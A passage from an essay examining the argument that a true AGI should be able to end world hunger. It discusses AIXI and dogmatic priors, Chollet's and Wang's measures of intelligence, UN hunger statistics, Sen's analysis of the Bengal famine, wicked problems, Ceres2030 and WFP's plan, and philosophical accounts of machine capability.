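A sceptic asked whether the system could write FizzBuzz from a description in English. FizzBuzz is an exercise that employers use to check whether an applicant can program at all. The program must print the numbers from 1 to 100, replacing multiples of three with "Fizz", multiples of five with "Buzz", and multiples of both with "FizzBuzz". The sceptic also asked whether the system could enter a programming contest, or at least beat a standard machine-learning method on a standard benchmark. If it could do none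 of these things, its designer should perhaps stop making such claims.

Another commenter objected that an AGI might be like an alien, and learn to interpret human language only late in its growth. The sceptic accepted this, but thought that an AGI must by definition be good at the sort of mental tasks that people are good at. The designer disagreed. He thought an AGI need not be good at any particular interesting task, as long as it can *become* good at the task when doing so serves its goals and it has suitable inputs and enough processing power. His own design had no language components.

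The designer claimed both that his system already wrote better programs than people do and that it could learn to do so. FizzBuzz was a fair test of the first claim but not of the second. When the sceptic asked for evidence of the first claim, the designer defended the second instead.

The second claim also has three conditions, on inputs, processing power and goals. As with the "proper experience" in Wang and Goertzel's statement, people could use these conditions to excuse any failure unless the designer specifies them beforehand. The condition on goals matters for hunger because a very able machine might not have the goal of feeding people.

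He did offer a way to work out what an AGI needs at the start. A designer draws a diagram of a complete human-level AGI and goes through its components one at a time, deleting any that the others could recreate, given the necessary inputs and processing power. The designer replaces any other component with the least that would allow the system to recreate the rest, until the diagram can't get any simpler. His own diagram had shrunk to a dozen general methods of induction, an architecture to link them, an internal language and some basic scaffolding. He expected the result to be slow at first and, like an infant, to spend much of its time "dreaming" about what it had experienced.

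This is a sensible exercise, but each deletion relies on a judgement that the remaining parts could learn to do the missing part's job, which the sceptic doubted. The designer wouldn't publish the details because he thought they were dangerous. One commenter told him that claiming results he couldn't show made him less credible.

### Where the options come from

A contributor to an AGI mailing list thought that researchers should begin with the problems an AGI must eventually solve, and with how these differ from the problems ordinary AI solves. He complained that the whole field instead worked on learning, believing that a good enough learner could go on to solve anything.

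As he described it, a learning program starts with a set of options, perhaps with a probability for each. It tests them, keeps the best, looks for more options like those, and repeats. In chess the options come from the rules, but he asked who supplies them in other problems. His example was a group of software agents in a virtual world that had learned to walk to a ball and pick it up by trying out many movements. If their programmer, rather than the agents themselves, had come up with the movements to try, then a person had done an important part of the work before any learning began. He thought that researchers tend to look at a problem from above, like a maze whose solution they already know, whereas people meet most problems from the inside, without knowing whether they are in a maze or in something with no clear structure.

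The contributor's question would have been a problem for GPS, whose users had to supply the operators. We think the best answer is to give the machine very basic options and let it combine them. For example, a machine that can press any of thirty keys can produce every possible plan for famine relief, and every letter to a minister, as a sequence of keystrokes, so nobody has to list the plans in advance. However, there are more than 10^147 sequences of a hundred keystrokes, and nearly all of them are gibberish, so the machine has to try the promising ones first. It can learn to do this better, but at the start it can only rely on the preferences its designer gave it. The question therefore becomes one about those first preferences, and about whether experience will correct them if they are bad.

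A researcher can also choose an end-problem that is itself about learning. *The "right" problem for AI*, a personal statement on a University of Aberdeen web page from about 2013, recommends trying to reproduce the development of human infants. The researcher would put a simulated infant into a world with realistic physics, give it blocks and rattles, and see whether it went through the same stages as real infants. Anyone could see if such a project failed, although nobody expects the simulated infant to know anything about food.

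### AIXI and the bad prior

If a learner had unlimited time and computing power, it might seem that a bad start couldn't matter for long. AIXI is as close as the literature gets to such a learner. It is the agent π that maximises

Σ w(μ) × V(π, μ), summing over every environment μ in E

E is again the set of computable environments (strictly, AIXI's set is somewhat larger), and V(π, μ) is the reward that π can expect in μ, with later rewards counting for less. The new symbol, w(μ), is the weight that AIXI gives to μ before seeing anything. Statisticians call these weights a prior. The usual choice is 2^(−K(μ)), which makes the sum essentially the Legg–Hutter score, so AIXI is by construction the agent with the highest score.

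In words, AIXI works like this:

1. It considers every possible way of behaving, and calculates how much reward each would bring in each environment.
2. It averages these rewards, using the weights, and takes the first action of the best plan.
3. It observes what happens, and moves weight away from environments in which that observation was unlikely and towards those in which it was likely.
4. It goes back to step 1 with the new weights.

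No real machine could complete the first step, but suppose one could. AIXI's prior is universal: it gives every environment some weight, however small, so AIXI never rules out the true environment in advance. This is enough for pure prediction. If the task is to predict a computable sequence of bits, switching to a different universal prior changes the number of mistakes by at most a constant. Some researchers hoped for a similar result when the agent also acts. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recounts their conjecture that AIXI would eventually act optimally in any computable environment.

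The conjecture is false, and *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) constructs an extreme example, called a dogmatic prior. For any computable way of behaving, there is a dogmatic prior that gives a lot of weight to an environment that is normal as long as the agent behaves that way. Once the agent does anything else, the environment gives no reward ever again, which the paper calls hell. With this prior, AIXI sticks to the chosen behaviour as long as its expected reward from doing so is above some tiny amount.

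To see why, suppose that AIXI runs a farm, that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that the chosen behaviour is to plant millet every year. The prior gives a weight of 10/11 to the hypothesis that planting anything else leads to hell, and 1/11 to all the other possibilities together. AIXI expects millet to bring an average reward of 0.3 whichever is true. Maize brings nothing if the first hypothesis is true and at most 1 if it is false, so its expected reward is at most 1/11, or about 0.09. AIXI therefore plants millet. Both hypotheses predicted the harvest equally well, so the weights stay the same, and so does the calculation every year after. Planting maize once would settle the question, but AIXI never does, because it always expects more reward from millet. It goes on planting millet forever, even if maize would have brought 0.9 every year.

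Leike and Hutter showed, in a corollary titled "Some AIXIs are Stupid", that some priors can bring AIXI's score on the Legg–Hutter measure as close as you like to the lowest possible. A dogmatic AIXI might, for example, predict only every third bit of a sequence correctly, which is worse than tossing a coin. They also found a prior under which all actions are equally good for an AIXI with a fixed lifetime, so its choice depends only on how it breaks ties. Leike's *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) added a prior that prevents AIXItl, the reduced version of AIXI, from acting at all.

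These results don't show that a sensible designer would choose a bad prior. Leike and Hutter call the ones they constructed unnatural, and point out that AIXI still learns to predict the results of what it actually does. They also mention that the agent does end up acting optimally if it considers only environments where it can always recover from a mistake and it looks further and further ahead. But nobody has found a good definition of a "natural" prior. Choosing a prior amounts to choosing a reference computer, and the computer behind a dogmatic prior need not be very strange. In the millet example, that computer could run any program written for an ordinary reference computer with at most four extra bits added.

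The remedy is to make the agent explore more than its beliefs justify. With Thompson sampling, for example, it picks a hypothesis at random, according to the weights, and acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true. Our farmer would eventually pick one on which maize is harmless. But Leike and Hutter warn that an agent that explores enough to overcome any prior has to do things it considers very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous. Planting a row of maize to see what happens risks little, but trying an untested food policy on a whole country could do great harm, and people would rightly stop a machine that tried to.

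A theorist therefore can't assume that a machine will learn eventually, even if it has unlimited time and computing power. Whether it will depends on its initial assumptions and how it explores, so she has to include both in her account of its initial capability. The result doesn't help the critic much beyond that, because it shows that some ideal learners stay stuck forever, and we can't infer from this that any particular machine is one of them.

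### Efficiency in acquiring skills

So far "able to become good" has been all or nothing. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, made it a matter of degree by defining intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, over some range of tasks. He argued that if developers know the task in advance, they can get as much skill as they like without any intelligence, either by building in knowledge of the task or by supplying unlimited training data. A measure of intelligence therefore has to take account of both. For a single task, his formula is roughly

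value × skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

and the system's intelligence is the average over all the tasks in its scope.

- *Value* is how much we care about the task. Chollet accepts that this is subjective.
- *Skill* is the level that the system reaches, or a level that we have decided is good enough.
- *Generalisation difficulty*, between 0 and 1, is the share of a good solution that one would still have to work out, given the system as built and the simplest program that did perfectly on the training examples.
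- *Priors*, also between 0 and 1, measure how much of the solution was in the system from the start.
- *Experience* is the relevant new information that the system receives while learning.

Chollet defines the last three using the lengths of shortest programs, like the K in the Legg–Hutter measure, so nobody can calculate them exactly. Invented numbers can still show how the formula works. Suppose two machines both reach a skill of 80 at forecasting harvests, the value is 1, and the generalisation difficulty is 0.5. Both started with priors of 0.1. One needed experience of 0.3, so it gets 80 × 0.5 / (0.1 + 0.3) = 100. The other needed 0.7, so it gets 80 × 0.5 / (0.1 + 0.7) = 50. The first machine scores higher because it needed less experience to forecast equally well.

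If a machine ended hunger by following a complete, working plan that somebody had given it, it would score zero for the task because it would have had nothing left to generalise. This seems right to us. The person who wrote the plan would deserve the credit for intelligence, although hungry people would benefit just as much either way.

Chollet rejects Turing's view that a child's mind starts out like a mostly blank notebook. Drawing on developmental psychology, he holds that people are born with assumptions about objects, agents that pursue goals, small numbers and the geometry of space, and that these assumptions are why people learn some things so quickly. He thinks a test that compares machines with people should assume the same innate knowledge and describe it explicitly. His account of what an AGI needs at the start is therefore fairly specific, and it does not include knowledge of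 agriculture.

Chollet's formula measures how efficiently a system uses information, but it leaves out time, computing power, energy and risk, which matter a great deal for hunger. A machine could get an excellent score and still take a century to learn. Chollet acknowledges this and expects that people will want to add these factors for particular applications. A speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's work, doubts that our sprawling everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficiency in acquiring skills, but finds it hard to deny that such efficiency is one manifestation of intelligence. Chollet could agree, since he offers his definition as a useful one, not as the only correct one.

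### A specialist and a learner

Suppose there are ten tasks, each scored out of 100. A specialist scores 90 on one and 0 on the other nine, and never improves. A learner scores 5 on all ten at first, but reaches 80 on any task after practicing it for ten hours.

| Test | Specialist | Learner |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist's own task, at the start | 90 | 5 |
| Specialist's own task, after practice | 90 | 80 |
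| Average of all ten tasks, at the start | 9 | 5 |
| Average of all ten tasks, after practice | 9 | 80 |
| Tasks with a score of at least 50, after practice | 1 | 10 |
| Tasks with a score of at least 85, after practice | 1 | 0 |

The specialist wins on its own task whenever we test. On average across tasks, it leads at the start but later falls far behind. If the learner gains a steady 7.5 points an hour, it overtakes the specialist's average after less than six hours of total practice, so tests at five and six hours would rank the two machines in opposite orders.

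The result depends as much on how we score the machines as on when we test them. With a pass mark of 85, the learner looks useless even after a hundred hours of practice. If we instead give the specialist's task 90 per cent of the weight, the specialist gets 81 and the fully practised learner 80. Someone who thinks hunger matters more than almost anything else will weight the tasks in roughly this way, but the resulting ranking shows how useful the machines are for one purpose, not how general they are.

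Wang (2022), in *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, explains why a single test can mislead. He uses S(t), a system's score at time t, to measure skill, and S′(t), the rate at which that score is changing, to measure learning ability, which he thinks is closer to what we mean by intelligence. If we know only a later score, we can't work out the rate, because we don't know where the system started. A third machine could score 80 on all ten tasks from the beginning because its builders had stored the answers, and after a hundred hours its results would be identical to the learner's.

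We can usually ignore this problem with people. Wang points out that we all start out with roughly similar abilities, so what someone can do later is a rough guide to how well they learn. That may be why it feels natural to judge a machine's intelligence by what it has achieved. For machines, Wang recommends dynamic testing, which means giving a test more than once and measuring the improvement. Chollet would add that the tasks should be new to the builders as well as to the machines.

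### Machines that start with a library

Today's language models are a poor comparison to an infant because, before release, developers train them on a vast amount of text, including a great deal about farming, trade and famine. Any current model can write FizzBuzz from an English description, which would have met the sceptic's first demand. But the exercise is all over the internet, so the answer was almost certainly in the model's training data.

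We could say that the model starts before its training, when it can do nothing, and that it has since learned an enormous amount from far more text than any person could read. Or we could say that it starts on the day of its release, count its knowledge as part of its initial capability, and ask how well it learns from then on. A theorist may choose either starting point, but she has to use it consistently. She can't credit the model with what it learned in training and then excuse its failures by saying that it has only just started.

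In the discussion under *Views on when AGI comes*, a LessWrong post, someone proposes a way to separate learning from stored knowledge. The test would be to remove everything about angular momentum from a model's training data, keep the material on momentum and on rotation, and then try to prompt the trained model to answer questions about angular momentum correctly. If it could, it would have put together an idea that nobody had given it. The proposer acknowledges that this might be very expensive. Someone in the same discussion thought people were still better at learning new concepts quickly from a few examples, but no longer considered this a big obstacle to AGI.

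Language models also count against the view that a machine must learn common sense before it can master language. The Aberdeen statement called language and translation the "wrong" problems to work on, because they depend on common sense that people begin to acquire in infancy. According to the statement, machines would not match people in language until researchers had worked out how a machine could learn common sense. Language models learned to translate and write fluently from text, without an infant's experience of handling objects. They may have learned common sense from the text too, but not before they learned language.

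This makes "it hasn't had time to learn" a weak reply to the objection when the system is a language model. If Huang is right that AGI has already arrived, it was trained on more text about hunger than any aid worker has read. Its defenders may be right that reading isn't the same as practice and that nobody has let it try, but then they should say what practice it needs.

### Rate, budget and deadline

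A theorist who claims that her machine will learn to solve a problem has to say how fast it will learn, what it may use, and when we should look at the results. Otherwise the claim is empty. She might say, for example, that after studying ten years of market prices from 200 districts for one week on a named computer, the machine will make at most half as many errors as before in predicting which districts will run short of food next season. She would also say that anyone may check this on 1 June. A machine that could not learn would probably fail this test.

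A researcher who doesn't say how fast the machine must improve can present any improvement, however small, as progress. If she sets no limit on data or computing power, she can respond to a failure by asking for more of either. And if she sets no deadline, she never has to admit that the machine has failed.

The known guarantee for AIXItl comes without numbers. In *AGI Mail-archiv (excerpt on AIXI)*, a set of mailing-list messages on Hutter's website, one contributor explains that AIXItl is provably as intelligent as any other program up to a given length, apart from constant factors. These factors cover its search through all those programs and may be very large. Another contributor estimates that the difficulty is much smaller than people think and that human-level AGI is feasible on silicon, but gives no figures. Both could accept the theorem, since it doesn't specify how long anyone would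 have to wait.

In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Wang (2019) defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". His lecture notes, *Objective and Path*, explain that an intelligent system should rely on finite processing capacity, work in real time and be open to unexpected tasks. A defender of such a system can't ask for unlimited time on its behalf, because coping with too little time is part of the definition. But the definition doesn't quantify these limits, so someone would have to do so for each machine.

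The designer on LessWrong estimated that building an AGI would take one to two decades, which run out in 2034 at the latest. His shorter estimate of two to five years depended on funding he didn't have, so missing it proves nothing. He never said how quickly the AGI would learn once it existed. In 1950, Turing came closer to what we are asking for by giving a date, an amount of storage and an estimate of the teaching needed.

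A critic could reasonably accept a reply with all three figures filled in, at least until the deadline. But the theorist would also have to say what counts as becoming good at the task. Anyone can check a FizzBuzz program by running it and reading the output. For world hunger, she would first have to say what the machine could practise on, and how it or anyone else could measure its progress.

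## What kind of problem world hunger is

Premise 3, that world hunger is an important problem, is obviously true if "problem" means a bad situation that ought to end. But "problem" can also mean a task that someone can set and someone else can complete, such as writing a FizzBuzz program. Premise 2 is about what a problem solver can solve, so the critic needs world hunger to be a problem in this second sense too.

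### Counting hungry people

The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and four other UN agencies publish a count of hungry people every year. *The State of Food Security and Nutrition in the World 2026* (FAO, 2026) estimates that 645 million people faced hunger in 2025. That is 7.8 per cent of the world's population, down from 8.6 per cent in 2022, according to the agencies' joint announcement (UNICEF, 2026). The estimates range from 608 million to 696 million, the figure that Swanson and colleagues mentioned.

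FAO calculates how many people get too little food, rather than identifying them one by one, by estimating how many calories a country's food supply provides per person, how unevenly people share them, and the least that people need. Suppose a country has 2,400 calories per person per day and everyone needs at least 1,800. If people's intakes follow a lognormal curve (a lopsided bell) with a standard deviation of 25 per cent of the average, about 15 per cent of them get too little. If the standard deviation rises to 30 per cent, about 20 per cent do, even though the country has the same amount of food.

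The agencies also survey people about their own experience, asking, for example, whether they have gone a whole day without eating because they lacked money. By this measure, 2.1 billion people sometimes had to settle for less food or worse food in 2025.

Both of these measures are meant to track long-term hunger. A separate publication, the Global Report on Food Crises, covers acute hunger in countries in crisis, where it is getting worse. The two trends don't contradict each other, because the reports cover different countries and different kinds of hunger, according to Knowledge4Policy (2026), a European Commission website that summarises the UN report under the same title. The UN report also shows some countries moving against the global trend. In Nigeria, the share of people with moderate or severe food insecurity rose from 34.7 to 76.5 per cent in about nine years.

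The causes of hunger vary by region. In the United Nations' *Press Conference by Máximo Torero, Food and Agriculture Organization's Chief Economist* (2026), held at the launch of the UN report, Torero attributed Africa's long rise in hunger to conflict, economic pressures and other shocks, with rapid population growth adding to the numbers. In Western Asia, the only subregion where hunger clearly increased in 2025, he mainly blamed conflict and displacement, together with high prices, falling currencies and dependence on imported food. The agencies project that 510 to 520 million people will still be hungry in 2030. Without the 2026 conflict in the Middle East, which made energy and fertiliser more expensive, their projection would have been 503 million.

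War matters even more for acute hunger. In 2025 it was the main cause for 147.4 million people in 19 countries, according to The New Nation, a Bangladeshi newspaper. Extreme weather was the main cause for 87.5 million people and economic shocks for 29.8 million. In late November 2026 two UN agencies warned that hunger would get significantly worse in 16 places over the next six months. *UN warns famine risks rising as hunger hotspots increase* (Schoenthaler, 2026) lists Sudan, South Sudan, Somalia, northern Nigeria and Yemen as facing the gravest threats.

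### Food that people cannot get

Bad weather and expensive fertiliser reduce harvests, but a lost job or a falling currency can leave people hungry while the shops are full. In *Poverty and Famines*, the economist Amartya Sen (1981) based his account of famine on the point that people can starve even when there is enough food, because they can't get it. In a market economy, what a person can eat depends on what she owns, including her ability to work, on what she can get for it by growing food, trading or earning a wage, and on any state benefits she receives. Sen calls all the combinations of goods she could obtain in these ways her exchange entitlement, and she is in danger of starving when none of them includes enough food. A poor harvest can put her in that position by raising prices, but so can losing her job, or other people getting richer and buying more food.

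Sen's best-known case is the Bengal famine of 1943, which killed about 1.5 million people by the official estimate and about three million by his. A cyclone, floods and a fungus had damaged the main rice crop, and the Japanese occupation of Burma had cut off imports, so the official inquiry blamed a shortage of rice. But by its own figures, the supply in 1943 was only about 5 per cent below the average of the previous five years, and 13 per cent above that of 1941, when there was no famine. Sen added wheat and allowed for population growth, using assumptions that favoured the inquiry's explanation. He still found more food per person in 1943 than in 1941.

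The big change was in how much rice people could get for their work. In the Birbhum district, rice cost 5.57 times as much in May 1943 as in December 1941, while an unskilled farm labourer's daily wage was 1.35 times as high, so a day's work bought about a quarter as much rice as before. Barbers did even worse, and by that summer a haircut was worth less than a fifth as much rice as before. In Calcutta, official and employers' schemes guaranteed food to more than a million workers. From March 1943 the government bought rice in the countryside at market prices, and prices there rose sharply. Between January 1943 and May 1944, 9.6 per cent of fishing families and 4.6 per cent of farm labourers' families became destitute, compared with 1.3 per cent of the families of peasants and sharecroppers, who could eat the rice they grew.

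Peter Bowbrick rejects Sen's analysis. He argues that Sen's facts are often inconsistent with his sources, and that applying the theory is more likely to cause famines than to cure them. The crop figures are weak, since nobody surveyed a sample of Bengal's rice crop until after the famine, and they could conceal a serious shortage. A wrong diagnosis would be dangerous. If there is enough food and labourers are too poor to buy it, giving them money will save them. If there isn't enough, the money will push up the price and somebody else will starve, unless more food arrives. Labourers could not afford rice in either case, so a relief official could not tell which remedy to use just by looking at who was hungry.

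### Describing hunger to GPS

A first attempt to describe world hunger in the way that GPS required might look like this:

- Start state: the world in 2025, with 645 million undernourished people.
- Goal: a world with none.
- Permitted moves: grow food, transport it, give people money, change laws, negotiate ceasefires.
- Test of success: FAO's estimate is zero.

The start state is uncertain by 88 million people, and there are hardly any data for some of the hungriest places. According to Knowledge4Policy, the UN report has no estimates of food insecurity for Somalia or Syria, and none for Sudan after 2018. UN Geneva (2026) adds that fewer countries can now produce reliable assessments than at any time in the past decade. Experts can also describe the same world very differently. In *How can the united nations university help fight hunger?*, a prize essay for that university, Ramesh Lal Bijlani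 cites one calculation that the world was short of 350 million million calories and another that its grain alone could give everyone more than 3,000 calories a day. He explains that food was badly distributed and that farmers fed much of the grain to animals. The number of hungry people also changes all the time, unlike the positions of the disks in the Tower of Hanoi, which change only when somebody moves them.

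People disagree about the goal, partly because people need more than calories. The UN aims to end hunger and all forms of malnutrition by 2030, which requires nutritious food. A healthy diet cost an average of $4.28 per day in 2025, adjusted for local prices. The extreme poverty line is $3 a day, so somebody just above it could not buy a healthy diet even if she spent all her money on food. We also have to choose between reducing the *share* of people who are hungry and reducing their *number*, which can move in opposite directions. From 2015 to 2025 the share fell from 8.0 to 7.8 per cent while the number rose by about 50 million (Raja, 2026, *UN: Global hunger stays stubbornly high as Africa becomes new epicentre*).

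People also disagree about which moves to permit. Bijlani thought some proposals were too slow, such as better education about nutrition, and others too harsh, such as having the state allocate resources by force. Some moves help one group and harm another. Lower vegetable prices, for example, help buyers but may ruin growers. FAO's *L'État de la sécurité alimentaire et de la nutrition dans le monde* (2026), the French summary of the UN report, calls reforms that would lower the cost of a healthy diet redistributive, and warns against pursuing them at the expense of decent rural livelihoods.

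GPS also needed to know which moves reduce which differences. Torero said that development aid to Africa fell by around a quarter in 2025, but the share of Africans who were hungry also fell slightly. He thought the figures might have been a lot better without the cuts, but that the net effect would be very difficult to work out. If FAO's chief economist cannot say how much difference those cuts made, nobody can give a program reliable information about the effects of smaller changes.

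Success is hard to test in practice because FAO does not report shares of undernourished people below 2.5 per cent. A panel of food experts that Raja quotes credits Brazil with having "eradicated hunger" through cash transfers, school meals and purchases from family farmers. But in a country of more than 210 million people, a share just below 2.5 per cent would still be about five million. The test also depends on how long success has to last. Brazil had already left FAO's map of hungry countries in 2014, but was back on it a few years later. Bijlani named North Korea as one of four developing countries that had nearly solved hunger, but a famine there in the 1990s killed at least several hundred thousand people.

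### Wicked problems and ill-structured ones

Horst Rittel, a design theorist, and Melvin Webber, a city planner, thought nearly all public policy problems were like this. In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973) they called such problems "wicked", meaning tricky or vicious, and contrasted them with "tame" ones like solving an equation. With poverty, one of their examples, you can't finish stating the problem until you have decided what to do about it. If you say that poverty is a lack of income, you have to ask whether the cause lies in the economy or in people's skills, and if it is skills, what is wrong with the schools, and so on.

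They listed ten features of wicked problems, and several fit hunger well. Planners stop when they run out of money, time or patience, because the problem has no definite end point. Solutions are better or worse, not right or wrong. Planners can't experiment freely, because every attempt has consequences for real people. And the explanation they choose determines the remedy, as in the dispute about Bengal.

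If Rittel and Webber are right, no person or machine could complete the task of ending hunger, so it would be unfair to mark a machine down for failing. However, the critic can reply that uncertainty about the exact goal matters only near the goal. Experts may disagree about whether a diet of rice and beans is good enough, but nobody doubts that a starving child in Sudan is hungry, or that a world with 100 million hungry people would be better than one with 645 million. A machine that brought about that reduction would have achieved something enormous, even if planning theorists did not consider the problem solved.

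Herbert Simon, one of the inventors of GPS, gave a different answer in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973), which came out in the same year as Rittel and Webber's paper but wasn't written in response to it. He set out what a perfectly well-structured problem would require, including a definite test of success, a way to represent every state the solver might reach and, if the solver has to act in the real world, a completely accurate account of what each move would do. Hardly any real problem meets these requirements. Even a whole game of chess doesn't, because nobody can calculate that far ahead. So failing to meet them doesn't set hunger apart from the problems that people solve every day.

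Simon's main example is an architect designing a house for a client who has only a vague idea of what she wants. The architect remembers from experience that a house needs a structure and a heating system, and starts on one of them. As he works, he remembers more specific requirements, until he reaches a question small enough for ordinary methods, such as how thick a beam should be. The answer may remind him of something else he has to consider, and he moves on to that. At any moment he is working on a well-structured problem, although designing the whole house was never one. Simon thought that much of what we call problem solving is giving problems a structure in this way. He also warned that a designer who works this way can neglect how the parts affect one another, and may have to undo earlier decisions.

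An architect's client can choose between a larger kitchen and a second bathroom if the budget won't cover both. Nobody has the authority to choose between cheap food for cities and good incomes for farmers on behalf of the whole world. Simon's method can divide much of the work on hunger into manageable pieces, but some of the remaining disagreements are about what people want, and dividing the problem doesn't settle those.

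### Two attempts to divide the problem

Miller, Domb and colleagues (2001) tried something very like Simon's approach in *Using the 76 Standard Solutions*, which begins with the remark that people often use "Solve World Hunger" as an example of an unsolvable problem. They practiced TRIZ, the Soviet inventor Genrich Altshuller's method for solving engineering problems. It includes 76 general solutions, such as adding a protective substance or replacing a substance with a field.

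They first divided the life of food into six stages, from demand through production and distribution to disposal, and then looked for specific problems at each stage. They were especially interested in waste, because by their figures more than 40 per cent of the world's food never reaches the people or animals it is meant for. One problem they chose was insects in stored grain, which they divided according to whether the insects had not yet arrived, were already eating the grain, or had laid eggs in it. For clean grain, the standard solutions led them to a storage bin, and then to raising the bin off the ground to make the grain easier to get out. For grain with insects in it, they considered insecticide, freezing and suffocating the insects with carbon dioxide. They also mention maize containing a protein that stops insects from using a vitamin they need.

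These are real problems with testable answers, and Miller and colleagues were right that an "unsolvable" problem can have many solvable parts. But their three cases, on insects, fertiliser and distribution, leave out demand, which they said offered a great opportunity. They list "Politics" and "Economic Policies" as constraints, but none of the cases is about changing either. They also say that the world already produces enough to feed everyone amply. If so, saving grain will not by itself help a labourer who can't afford to buy any, although it will help a farmer whose own stores the weevils were eating.

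Ceres2030 was a much larger attempt, by Cornell University, the International Food Policy Research Institute and the International Institute for Sustainable Development. Its researchers asked which measures would help end hunger by 2030 and what they would cost. There was far more research than they could read, so they used machine learning to sort it. The software labelled summaries of papers by the measures studied, the location and the type of results, so that the researchers could pick out the relevant studies and assess them in detail. They published their conclusions in 2020.

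They recommended ten measures. Some were for people whom markets tend to exclude, such as expanding social protection, training young people in rural areas and helping farmers join farmers' organisations. Others were for farms, including crops that can withstand a changing climate, better feed for livestock, and advisers to help farmers use new methods. The rest dealt with food after harvest, such as reducing losses of fruit and vegetables as well as grain, and supporting the small firms that process and transport food. According to an economic model, the extra public spending would be $33 billion a year until 2030, $14 billion of it from donors and $19 billion from low- and middle-income countries. This spending would also double the incomes of small farmers and keep agricultural emissions within the limits of the Paris climate agreement.

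Ceres2030 counted hunger as ended when no more than 3 per cent of people were undernourished. If every country finished at exactly 3 per cent, about 255 million people would still be hungry in a world of 8.5 billion. People chose this threshold, which may well be sensible, and they also chose the questions and judged the studies. The software did the narrow task of sorting papers.

### What counts as solving it

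"Solving" world hunger can mean finding a plan that would end it, getting people to adopt that plan, or actually ending hunger. Bijlani similarly wrote that scholars can only suggest methods and that governments have the means to apply them. Ceres2030 is a solution in the first sense if its model is roughly right. Nobody has tested this, because donors did not provide the extra money. The New Nation reported that funding for areas in food crisis instead fell in 2025 to its 2016–17 level.

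An exchange with Elon Musk illustrates how easily people confuse these senses. In October 2021 David Beasley, then head of the UN's World Food Programme (WFP), appealed to Musk and other billionaires for $6 billion to save 42 million people from starving. CNN turned this into a headline claiming that 2 per cent of Musk's wealth could solve world hunger. Musk answered on Twitter that he would immediately sell Tesla shares and pay for it if WFP could describe exactly how $6 billion would solve world hunger. Beasley replied that the headline was wrong and the money would not solve world hunger.

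WFP published a plan in November, with a budget of $6.6 billion:

| Purpose | Cost |
|---|---|
| Food and its delivery | $3.5 billion |
| Cash and food vouchers | $2 billion |
| Running the programme in each country | $700 million |
| Global and regional management | $400 million |

WFP promised to use this money to give 42 million people in 43 countries one meal a day for one year, and so avert the risk of famine. That comes to 43 cents per person per day. WFP didn't promise to feed them in the second year, or to do anything about the hundreds of millions of other undernourished people. Musk gave away about $5.7 billion in Tesla shares that month, but they went to his own foundation.

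WFP's plan would be fairly easy to describe to GPS, since it has a definite group of people, a short list of actions and a result that auditors can check. But WFP made it easy to describe by replacing world hunger with a much smaller problem that recurs every year. For 2027, WFP needs $12.1 billion to help 91 million people, according to Global Issues' *WFP plans to assist 91 million in 2027 as hunger crisis deepens* (2026).

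The critic therefore has to say what she means by "solve". If she means finding a plan, people with some help from narrow software may have done it in 2020, and an AGI that produced a similar plan would pass her test without feeding anybody. Her objection gets its force from the other sense, ending hunger, but a machine with an excellent plan could fail that test because nobody paid to carry the plan out.

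## Whether more intelligence would end hunger

Suppose that a food ministry is advised by a machine that can read every market report in the country and draft excellent plans, but has no money, land or authority. A year later, people are as hungry as before. Perhaps the machine wasn't intelligent enough, or perhaps the country lacked something else. The critic's argument depends on the first explanation, because premise 2 is about what a general problem solver *can* do, and a machine that lacks only a budget may already have the ability.

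### Ability and opportunity

In cases like this, philosophers distinguish between *specific* and *general* abilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) describes a trained tennis player standing at the service line with a racquet and a ball. Nothing prevents her from serving, so she has the specific ability to serve. An equally well-trained player who is miles from any court, without a racquet, has only the general ability. On one view, a specific ability is a general ability plus an opportunity to use it.

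The adviser may be like the player without a racquet, in which case its failure shows very little about its ability. But we know the player can serve because she has done it many times. No machine has ever ended hunger in a country, so a theorist who says her machine has the general ability to do so has to infer it from other evidence, such as success on a smaller scale.

On the traditional conditional analysis, you have an ability to do something if and only if you would do it if you tried. Harding and Sharadin adapt this definition to AI in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, proposing that a model can do a task if there are some background conditions in which it reliably succeeds whenever it "tries". They count the model as trying to do the task if that aim best explains its output, without assuming that the model has a will.

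They illustrate this with addition. Suppose someone asks a language model for 23 + 34, and it answers 57. If the model was adding, its answer should change when we replace 23 with 24 and stay the same when we write "plus" instead of "+". If the user had first told the model to answer 57 to everything, changing the numbers would make no difference, and the correct answer would be a coincidence.

We could test the ministry's adviser in a similar way:

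1. Collect the records of many past food crises, and decide what would count as a good plan for each.
2. Ask the adviser for plans under several sets of conditions, for example with different wording or different tools.
3. Change a fact that matters, such as the price of grain in one district, and check that the plan changes. Then reword the request and check that the plan stays the same in substance.
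4. Discard the plans that fail these checks, since they weren't real attempts, and see how many of the rest are good.

The fourth step matters for premise 4 because most of the systems that people now call general have never tried to end hunger, so we can't count them as having failed at it. A chatbot that helps a student with an essay on famine, for example, is not trying to end one, in Harding and Sharadin's sense or any other. The lack of failed attempts doesn't prove that these systems would succeed, and Harding and Sharadin warn against crediting a model with an ability if it tries on only a narrow range of cases.

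They also discuss a model that could produce something harmful but has a perfect filter on its output. The model keeps its general ability but can't exercise it in that setting. Philosophers say the filter "masks" the ability. A minister who never acts on any of the plans he is given has much the same effect.

However, the phrase "some background conditions" is very broad. If every government followed her instructions and donors paid every bill, an experienced aid official might be able to end hunger without being a superhuman problem solver. Under present conditions, perhaps no adviser could. Harding and Sharadin account for this by allowing narrower claims about what a model can do in a particular setting. For hunger, the critic and the theorist would have to agree on a budget and a set of legal powers before debating the machine's ability.

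### The reply that hunger is political

Many people would reply to the critic that hunger persists only because money and authority are missing. On this view, the world grows enough food, and people starve because they can't get it, as Sen argued about Bengal. Experts have known for years which measures would help, and Ceres2030 estimated their cost, but donors didn't pay, and some governments and armies keep food from people. People who hold this view conclude that hunger is no test of intelligence, because a cleverer machine would not change what donors, governments or armies want.

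Many educated people in hungry countries can't find work that uses their education, which suggests that a shortage of thinking isn't those countries' main problem. This is limited evidence, because a machine might be much faster or better informed than another graduate, and could give the same advice to a million farmers at once.

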